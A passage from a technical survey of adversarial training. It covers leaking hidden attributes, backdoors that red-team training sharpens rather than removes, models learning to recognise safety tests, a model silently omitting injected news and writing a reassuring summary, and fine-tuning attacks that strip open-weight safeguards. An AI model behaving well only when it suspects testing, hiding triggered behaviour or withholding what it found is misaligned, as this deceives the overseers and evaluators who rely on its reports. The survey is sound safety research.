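where L is the loss on a prediction. The adversary learns to predict z. The encoder and the task classifier learn to predict y, and the encoder also learns to raise the adversary's loss. The number λ sets how much that second goal counts.

A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary allows all three parts to train at once. The layer passes the representation on unchanged during the forward pass and multiplies gradients by −λ during the backward pass. The adversary's weights receive the ordinary gradient, so it gets better at reading z, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient and makes z harder to read.

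If z takes two values equally often and the adversary's accuracy falls to 50%, someone reading the training log could conclude that the representation no longer contains z.

### A new classifier finds what the old one missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested that conclusion on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and another was whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender and age group. The task labels and the attributes were evenly balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

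For emoji sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there; after 50 epochs it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, the sampling error is about one point either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The table shows how well a new classifier could read each attribute from an ordinary encoder and from one trained against an adversary.

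| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, adversarially trained encoder | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

Training removed more than half of the readable information about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the information about gender. The training adversary's accuracy was close to chance in every case, so it did not reveal this difference.

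These figures probably understate the leak, because the new classifier trained on the same tweets the encoder had learned to represent without the trait. On a fresh set of 166,000 tweets for the sentiment task, the classifier identified race correctly 59.7% of the time.

### How the information survives

The adversary's accuracy measures only what that adversary can read at that moment. Suppose the attribute z is either 1 or −1 and the encoder stores it in the first of two coordinates, as h = (z, 0). An adversary that reads the first coordinate is always right. If the encoder changes to h = (0, z), the same adversary gets only zeros and does no better than chance, but a new classifier that reads the second coordinate is always right. The adversary would eventually learn to read the second coordinate, but by then the encoder may have moved the information again. This is a form of the cycling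 that can occur when two learners train against each other.

A lagging adversary probably doesn't fully explain the tweet results. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary every few epochs, and letting it train for several epochs before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither change worked better than their earlier methods.

They also ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder removes the trait only from its training tweets. New classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10% were still 58.1% to 64.3% accurate.

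Rare words may explain part of the leak, because they appear too seldom in training for an encoder to learn to hide what they reveal. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found the tweets for which at least nine of the ten new classifiers labelled the author correctly. Words in those tweets were rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which the classifiers split evenly. But most of the leak came from the recurrent network that combines the words. A new classifier reached 59.3% accuracy when the researchers joined word embeddings from a leaky encoder to the recurrent network from a less leaky one. It reached 67.8% when the recurrent network came from the leaky encoder and the embeddings from the other.

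### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

An obvious remedy is to train against a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once, while keeping the final test classifier the same size.

Five adversaries trained together gave the best result for race in the sentiment task, cutting the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%. Two adversaries raised it slightly, to 57.4%. For gender, five adversaries reduced accuracy from 58.5% to 54.1%. With ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn the task.

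The other changes were less predictable. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units instead of 300 raised age leakage from 57.3% to 60.2%, worse than with no adversary. Setting λ to 3 raised race leakage in the sentiment task to 60.2%, and setting it to 5 reduced task accuracy to chance. No setting removed an attribute completely or worked best in every case.

Changing how the encoder and adversary take turns in training has helped in at least one case. In *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019) wanted to let hospitals share representations of medical notes without exposing patients. Their adversaries had to judge whether two sequences came from the same sentence or whether one contained a substitute for a private word, drawn from that word's N nearest neighbours among word embeddings. After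 joint training with gradient reversal, they froze the encoder and trained the adversary for 20 more epochs, and its accuracy rose above 80%.

They then used a procedure that trains the adversary on a frozen encoder first and afterwards alternates between the two, one epoch at a time. They also changed the encoder's loss to

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big|L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{random}}\big|$$

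where L_random is the loss of a coin toss, about 0.69 for two options. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the adversary as wrong as possible, but an adversary that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right, since anyone can flip its answers. The new loss is lowest when the adversary is guessing.

After 50 more epochs of training on the frozen encoder, the adversary was still at chance with up to 500 possible neighbours, but did better than chance with 1,000. Friedrich and colleagues changed both the schedule and the loss, so it is unclear which mattered more. They also continued training the old adversary, and a newly initialised one might have found something different.

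### When the attribute is correlated with the task

Sometimes no adversary could succeed, because the task itself gives the attribute away. Suppose the attribute matches the task label with probability p, and the task classifier is right with probability q. If its mistakes don't depend on the attribute, anyone can guess the attribute from the predicted label and be right with probability

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

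When p is one half, this is one half for any q, so a perfect task classifier need not reveal anything about the attribute. When p is 0.8, a perfect task classifier reveals the attribute 80% of the time, and the developer can lower that figure only by making the classifier worse at its task. A developer who wanted to remove a language model's knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping its knowledge of ordinary biology would face the same kind of conflict.

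Elazar and Goldberg also trained on unbalanced data in which, for example, 80% of positive tweets came from one group and 80% of negative tweets from the other. With that split, the model's 76.8% task accuracy would by itself let an attacker identify the group about 66% of the time. To avoid counting this as a leak, they trained and tested the new classifier on balanced data. It still identified race 60.6% of the time, down from 73.5% without an adversary. Using five adversaries lowered this to 58.6%, but every larger adversary raised it.

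In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of leak in a network that predicts a mouse's age from its gene activity. An adversary tries to read the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring equipment and the study that supplied the sample. To keep the adversary from falling behind, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates to the encoder. The adversary's predictions matched the true attributes less and less closely during training, but a new logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them. Giving the adversary more weight usually reduced the leak, though not steadily.

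Logistic regression is a far simpler classifier than the multi-layer adversary used in training, yet it could detect the remaining information. A developer therefore can't assume that only a more powerful attacker would find it.

Paul and colleagues relate the result to a standard bound on how well a predictor h carries over from a source domain to a target domain:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{source}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda^*$$

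The ε terms are error rates, and d measures how easily predictors of the allowed kind can tell the two domains apart. The last term, λ*, is the lowest combined error that a single predictor can achieve on both domains. Adversarial training tries to reduce d. If the same gene activity indicates different ages in different tissues, λ* stays large, and hiding the tissue makes age harder to predict. Training then favors keeping some information about the tissue. The bound explains why, but it concerns errors on the task and doesn't predict how much of that information a new classifier will recover.

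### Red-team training can sharpen a trigger

An unwanted behaviour can also survive training undetected. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, then behaves differently. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One trigger was a sign in the prompt that the year was 2024. They then tried to train the behaviour away. For adversarial training, they trained the models to respond safely to red-team prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour without the trigger.

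After adversarial training, the backdoored models stopped misbehaving on the red-team prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as a case where adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor.

If a red-team prompt elicits the unwanted behaviour without the trigger, the model has responded to something that only resembles the trigger. Training can correct this false alarm either by removing the behaviour or by making the model recognise its trigger more precisely. The invented numbers below show how often a model misbehaves in each case.

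| Prompts | Before training | If training removes the behaviour | If training sharpens the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts, no trigger | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts with the trigger | 95% | 0% | 95% |

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the first row, which is the same in both cases. The developer can't distinguish them from the training loss either, because it is computed only on prompts without the trigger. Sharpening may also require a smaller change to the model, which would make it the easier solution to reach through training.

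The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues depends on knowing the trigger, which they had planted. It shows that red-team training can leave an existing conditional behaviour in place, but not whether ordinary training produces such behaviour, or how often. A harmful tendency that arose by accident might respond to a vague mixture of cues instead of a clear signal in the prompt, and might be easier or harder to remove.

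### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's activations, so it can in principle set off a backdoor without finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models in which an earlier team had planted backdoors. Each model gave helpful answers to harmful requests when the input contained its trigger.

The researchers assumed that a developer knows roughly what the unwanted behaviour is but not what triggers it. They used DPO to train each model to prefer harmless answers, with a separate set of harmful texts as the bad examples. In the latent version, an attack on the hidden activations at four layers pushed the model towards the harmful answers during this training. Some runs also included approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed.

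The table shows the average reward model score for replies to prompts containing the trigger, for four of the five backdoors. Safer replies score higher.

| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with latent attacks | Latent attacks and approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
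| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

DPO alone raised three of the four scores noticeably but left them all negative. On the fifth model, it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Latent attacks did much better on every model and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

Comparing each model's score with and without the trigger is also useful, because a model that has lost its backdoor should score about the same either way. For "SpyL4bb", the difference fell from 8.4 in the original model to 1.1 after latent training. For "ILoveAppleJuice", it fell from 8.0 to 3.9, so that trigger kept about half its effect.

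Sheshadri and colleagues tested different models and a different kind of backdoor from those in *Sleeper Agents*, so their evidence doesn't fully support their suggestion that latent training solves the problem that paper raised. Their attack also needs examples of the bad behaviour as targets, so a developer who suspects that a model has a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what it is couldn't use the attack in this form.

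Casper and colleagues' untargeted attack needs no such examples, but their results were more mixed. In one experiment, they planted eight keyword triggers in Llama 2 7B Chat, each of which made the model produce a nonsensical string. They then fine-tuned the model on desirable text while attacking either its embeddings or its activations. With one dataset, attacking the activations removed the triggers more effectively for the same loss of performance on ordinary text. With another dataset and the same triggers, attacking the embeddings worked better. Under some settings, both kinds of training made the model more likely to produce the planted string, and so did training with random shifts to the activations.

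Casper and colleagues tested image classifiers that had two kinds of trigger, patches pasted onto the picture and natural features that certain pictures already contained. They scored each method on the best trade-offs it achieved between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered ones. For patches, latent training's improvement was 68% greater than ordinary adversarial training's, but for natural features it was only 1.5% greater. An accidental trigger in a real model would probably look more like a natural feature, so success against artificial triggers may be a poor guide to success against real ones.

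### Can training teach a model to recognise tests?

A developer might create a trigger by accident. If training rewards a model for behaving well in scenarios that resemble safety tests, the model could learn to behave well only when it detects that resemblance. The most detailed public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on how they tested a new model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model often remarked that it was being tested. It made such remarks, or refused because of the same suspicion, in about 13% of transcripts from an automated system that plays out scenarios with the model. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute found unprompted remarks of this kind in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception,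 found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of its cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

These remarks became more common during training. To see whether the model's internal representations had changed too, Anthropic compared an early version with the final one using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that researchers can often match to concepts. One test set consisted of honeypots, scenarios that seem to offer the model a chance to do something seriously wrong. These closely resembled scenarios used in training, and the feature that grew the most on them was one representing fake or suspicious content. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

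The model had also made similar remarks during training, mostly in exercises about high-stakes decisions by agents. Anthropic thinks the remarks are related to its expanded safety training, which covered behaviours like those in the tests, but it doesn't claim to know their full origin. Training seems to have made the model's suspicion more prominent, but may not have made it any better at spotting tests. When the UK institute asked it directly whether a scenario was a test or real use, it did about as well as earlier models.

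To find out whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to that suspicion. The model then misbehaved more in some tests, mostly by cooperating more with misuse, but even in the worst case it behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Recognising tests therefore explains part of its better scores on some tests, but not all of the improvement.

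In response, Anthropic changed the training of its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. It removed the kinds of training it suspected, including everything that resembled a honeypot, and added nothing to discourage remarks about tests. An early version made fewer such remarks than Sonnet 4.5, but they became more common as training went on, and the final model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5.

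If honeypot training were the main cause, removing it should have had a more lasting effect. Anthropic now suspects that part of the cause was training the model to think about why a user might send a particular prompt, since one possible reason is to test the model. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models differ in many other ways. Suppressing the relevant representations had a weaker effect on behaviour in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, and suppressing random features sometimes had effects of a similar size. The change in training may therefore have made the model's recognition of tests affect its behaviour less, without making that recognition less frequent.

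For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic monitored these features during training. One class of them was active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. An exercise can make a model suspect a test without resembling a honeypot. Some of these transcripts came from an exercise meant to stop the model from being drawn into increasingly emotional conversations, which began with many prewritten turns. Others involved problems the model had come to believe were impossible, such as proving a false theorem.

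Removing honeypots has not ended the trend either. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

These reports show that models can increasingly recognize tests as training proceeds, and that this can affect results. They give some reason to suspect training on test-like scenarios, but don't isolate it as the cause. They come from a single company, and models from other developers may differ.

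### An omission learned from prompt-injection training

Opus 4.5 also showed a form of concealment with a clearer link to adversarial training. In one test of an early version, the model offered to search the web for recent research on how neural networks work. The automated tester supplied invented news stories about Anthropic closing its team in that field amid a scandal. The model didn't mention the stories and wrote a reassuring summary from what it already knew.

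Anthropic believes the cause was training against prompt injection, which taught the model to ignore suspicious tool results. The model's activations support this explanation. Features linked to ignoring prompt injections and to holding back one's true thoughts were both active. Both were also active in a number of training transcripts in which the model silently ignored an injected instruction.

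Much of this training aimed for silence, and a test that counts obeyed injections would score all of these cases as successes. A developer who wants the model to report suspicious content has to reward reporting and test for it separately.

### Training a fresh classifier on frozen representations

When the adversary in training was a classifier, the developer should freeze the finished model and train new classifiers on its representations. One of these should have the same design as the training adversary, so that any gap in performance between the two comes from the training process. A logistic regression takes little computation, and it was enough to expose the leak in the age predictor. A larger network may find information that the other two miss.

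The result needs two baselines. The same classifier trained on the original model shows how much information about the attribute was there before, and a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels shows chance accuracy with this amount of data. The test set should be balanced so that the task label doesn't predict the attribute. It should also include examples not used in the adversarial training, since the leak in the Twitter experiment was larger on those. When accuracy is near 50%, about 2,400 test examples give a margin of error of two percentage points, and about 9,600 give one point.

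Training may remove information from the layer that the adversary reads but leave it in others, so the developer should test several layers and several positions in the text.

Chance-level classifier accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better classifier might still detect it. Even information that a classifier can detect doesn't necessarily affect what the model does.

In Opus 4.6, an association outlasted the behaviour it had caused. An early version responded to a certain prompt by inventing instructions from a well-known published experiment on AI models. The final version no longer did this, but when Anthropic applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to a harmless reply to the same prompt, the descriptions still referred to the experiment.

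### Planting a trigger as a control

The developer can test whether a training method removes hidden behaviour or only hides it better by giving it a known behaviour to remove. This takes a copy of the model, which must never go into use:

1. Train the copy to show a harmless but unmistakable behaviour, such as adding an odd phrase, whenever it sees a chosen trigger.
2. Measure how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, without it, and with near misses such as a neighbouring year.
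3. Apply the full adversarial training to the copy. The people or models that write the attacks must not know the trigger.
4. Repeat the measurements, and compare them with those from a second copy that received ordinary fine-tuning of the same length.

If the behaviour disappears for near misses but not for the trigger, the training has taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. If it disappears everywhere, the method can remove at least this kind of behaviour. The comparison copy is needed because ordinary fine-tuning may also weaken the behaviour.

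Testing with one trigger isn't enough, because latent training removed some backdoors almost completely and left others half intact. A useful set of triggers would include a keyword, a natural feature of the situation and a combination of several facts. The tests should also cover different triggered behaviours, because training that targets harmful answers may not affect anything else.

### Testing in situations unlike the training scenarios

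If a model behaves well only when a scenario looks like a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem. The developer needs situations that differ from the training scenarios in setting, style and source. Real usage is the best place to find them when privacy rules allow it. Anthropic replayed 9,000 past requests from its own programmers to Opus 4.6 and found no signs of sabotage. If the method would have spotted any sabotage, the true rate on requests like these is probably below about one in 3,000. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 write the next reply in real conversations where earlier models had flattered users with false beliefs.

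When real data isn't available, filtering out implausible scenarios helps a little. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 scored about 25% higher on test recognition without such a filter. Writing each scenario in two versions is more informative. One version resembles the training exercises and the other resembles ordinary work, with the same opportunity to misbehave in both. If the model misbehaves in 1% of the first kind and 6% of the second, its good behaviour partly depends on recognising the exercise.

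A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the transcripts in which it mentions being tested is not enough. A developer with access to the activations can suppress the features linked to tests and run the scenarios again. The developer must also suppress random features of similar strength as a control, because the disturbance alone can change behaviour. If misbehaviour rises only when the test-related features are suppressed, the original results understated it.

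## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer can't monitor them, filter the model's output or withdraw the copy. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of these models thoroughly test what they do once the safeguards are gone.

Removing a model's safeguards takes little work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods of making safeguards resist retraining consistently fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), two small models became much more likely to carry out harmful requests after fine-tuning on general instructions with no safety-related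 questions.

One response is to simulate this retraining inside the training loop and adjust the original weights so that it fails.

### How tamper-resistant training works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

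Here attack(θ) denotes the weights an attacker gets by fine-tuning the released weights θ. The tamper-resistance loss 𝓛_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, and 𝓛_retain is low when the original model is still useful. The two λs balance these losses.

In the main experiments, the aim was to keep Llama 3 8B from using knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The researchers first applied an ordinary safeguard, which pushed the model's activations on such text towards random vectors. Each training update then went as follows:

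1. Draw an attack from a small set. For biology there were six, which differed in their data and learning rate.
2. Run the attack on the current weights for 64 fine-tuning steps.
3. At several points along the way, measure the tamper-resistance loss on text that the attack did not train on.
4. Average the gradients of these losses and add a gradient that preserves performance on harmless text.
5. Restore the weights from before the attack and apply the combined gradient to them.

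The loop repeated this 750 times. The fourth step relies on a shortcut. If the attack moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ + Δ, the exact gradient of the loss with respect to θ is

$$\Big(I+\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

Computing ∂Δ/∂θ requires differentiating through all 64 steps, so TAR drops that term and uses only the gradient at θ′. This treats the attack as a fixed shift, although changing the original weights would also change the attack's path.

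The choice of loss also mattered. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed low in later ones, so the attacker soon recovered. They had more success rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step.

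### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each. The table gives average accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated subjects before any attack.

| Subject | Undefended model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Unrelated subjects, undefended to TAR |
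|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% to 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% to 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% to 60.7% |

The attacks undid most of RMU's effect but little of TAR's. In exchange, TAR lost between 7 and 13 percentage points on unrelated subjects.

A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against it, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model. Before those attacks, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one, so TAR had made the model easier to jailbreak for people who don't modify its weights.

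Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness varied when the attacker trained only small adapters, whereas all the simulated attacks had updated every weight, or used some unfamiliar learning rates. They also describe an attack that broke earlier versions by switching between harmless and biological text partway through. Adding a 64-step version to training cut accuracy after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch particular weaknesses, but it also means the protection depended on which attacks the researchers had thought to simulate.

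### Reruns that overturned the results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards noise. The researchers mostly tested each defence against the kinds of attack it was claimed to resist.

They began by repeating three of the original attacks on TAR's biology model five times each, using the original code and changing only the random seed. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack raised accuracy above 60% with at least one seed, which is close to the undefended model's score. The original code for RepNoise had always used the training examples in the same order. Once the order could vary, RepNoise also failed at two of the three learning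 rates.

Qi and colleagues' results led Tamirisa and colleagues to find a bug in their tests. A software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks presented the data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. The first version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. With the bug fixed, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and varied from run to run after that.

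Fraser and colleagues found a similar spread without any defence. One small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests across fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. A defence that appeared to lower this figure by nine points in a single run might have had no effect.

An attacker can also keep trying seeds until one works. If an attack succeeds with one seed in five, a developer who tests a single seed has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker who tries ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

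Other small changes also affected the results:

- **Training code.** Replacing the original fine-tuning code with a widely used public version made attacks on both defences more reliable.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** With the original schedules, the attacker's loss jumped in the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. A gentler schedule mostly removed the jump, and the attack then recovered most of the knowledge every time. TAR may therefore have worked largely by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which resembles the early spike that the entropy loss was meant to avoid.
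- **Prompt template.** The first released biology model scored about 25% in the standard test format. Using the chat template and reading the answers from the model's full replies raised this to over 45%, before any fine-tuning. A later release fixed the problem but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Fine-tuning on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored much of the restricted knowledge. The model should not have been able to relearn that knowledge from this text, so it probably still had it. Tamirisa and colleagues had run a similar check with economics texts and saw accuracy rise only from 28.1% to 30.1%, but they used a much lower learning rate.

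Averaging results across attacks hid some of these weaknesses. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's first evaluation, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two attacks trained adapters, and those two largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be about 31%. That looks safe, but an attacker would use one of the two that work.

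### Why the protection runs out

If the simulated attack has K steps and passes through the weights θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_K, the tamper-resistance loss is roughly

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k)$$

This sum doesn't depend on what happens after step K, so training can minimize the loss and still leave a model that becomes harmful if fine-tuning continues past step K.

The protection can last beyond the K steps simulated in training. TAR simulated 64 steps and held up for about 500, probably because the region in which fine-tuning makes no progress extends past the points that training checked. But the size of that region depends on K. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, each increase delayed when a real attack began to succeed.

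Raising K takes much more compute for the developer, who has to repeat the simulation at every update. Over 750 updates, simulating 64 steps each time takes 48,000 steps. Simulating 3,375 each time would take about 2.5 million, and an attacker could respond by training for another 3,375. The developer also has to choose K before release, while the attacker can decide when to stop after seeing the weights.

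### Fifteen defences and four losses

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that the same limitation affects the whole field. They surveyed fifteen defences and found two strategies. *Anchoring* is meant to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. *Self-destruction* allows this but is meant to ruin the model's general ability at the same time, so that it is useless to the attacker.

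The fifteen defences use four loss templates, with one defence combining two of them:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Robust basin:}\quad & \lambda\,C(\theta)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J(\theta+\delta)\\
\text{Information removal:}\quad & J(\theta)+\alpha\,P(\theta)-\beta\,H(\theta)\\
\text{Look-ahead:}\quad & J(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta'),\quad \theta'=\text{weights after a simulated attack}\\
\text{Coupling trap:}\quad & J(\theta)+T(\theta)
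\end{aligned}$$

In all four, the loss J is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. C covers only ordinary ability. An attacker tries to lower H, the loss on harmful answers.

A robust basin keeps the model aligned under any small change δ to its weights or activations, but only up to a chosen limit ε. Information removal uses P to strip useful structure from the released model's activations on harmful text. Look-ahead defences such as TAR use R to penalise the result of a simulated attack, and several simulate only one step. A coupling trap uses T to train the model so that getting better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary tasks, but further training may break that link.

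Each loss therefore assumes a limited attacker, but nothing keeps real attackers within those limits after release. Zloczower and colleagues predicted that longer fine-tuning would weaken the protection.

### The 72 runs

To test this, they applied six defences to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B:

| Defence | Template | What it trains for |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Robust basin | Refusals that survive shifts in activations |
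| VAA | Robust basin | Alignment that survives weight changes, with extra weight on the examples the model handles worst |
| SAM-unlearning | Robust basin | Forgetting that survives small weight changes |
| Booster | Look-ahead | Little progress for the attacker after one harmful step |
| CTRAP | Look-ahead | Useless replies to ordinary dialogue after one harmful step |
| SDD | Coupling trap | Fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests |

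The researchers attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which made 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Every attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each attack, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1, and general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the defended models became more harmful within the first epoch, as the undefended ones did. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

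The count of 72 makes the defences sound more uniformly weak than they were, since a rise of 0.022 matters much less than one of 0.520. The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, which scored no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But it started with much less general ability than the undefended Zephyr (0.425 compared with 0.664), and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. A longer attack might still have broken it.

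In some runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. At the highest learning rate, CTRAP on Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521 in harmfulness, while its ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. For VAA on Qwen3, the attacker gained little, because harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, close to guessing. Vaccine on Llama 2 had the worst outcome for a defender, because both harmfulness and ability rose, from 0.013 to 0.393 and from 0.451 to 0.537 respectively.

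The experiment used one seed per run and one harmful dataset, and it left out TAR and every information-removal defence. Zloczower and colleagues also had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove knowledge of biology, so its results are weaker evidence about the original method. Still, the attack was ordinary and not tailored to any particular defence, and more elaborate attacks could well do better.

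### A standard test for tampering

Developers have tested these defences with different attacks, datasets and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared set of tests, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and an attack on the model's internal representations.

For each model and attack, the software tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that produces the most harmful model. The attacked model may lose no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, the search can pick models that comply with every request but retain little knowledge. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the search selected only for harmfulness.

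Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five published defended versions of Llama 3 8B. For every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The published TAR model's worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended Llama. Most of this gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The 10% limit doesn't count this loss because it is measured from the defended model's own score, so the loss has to be reported separately.

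They also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. Most made little difference to the average score under malicious attacks. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Another experiment shows that protection can depend on the length and strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, tuned Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which would make it look very effective if this were the only test. Under the full attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

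### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A developer who trains a model from scratch can avoid simulating an attacker by leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

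They compared these models with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. They left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train, so there is no direct comparison between TAR and data filtering.

Filtering has a different weakness, because the model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and documents in the prompt. Filtering also targets knowledge, so it offers little help against harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text.

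### Plotting harm against attack length

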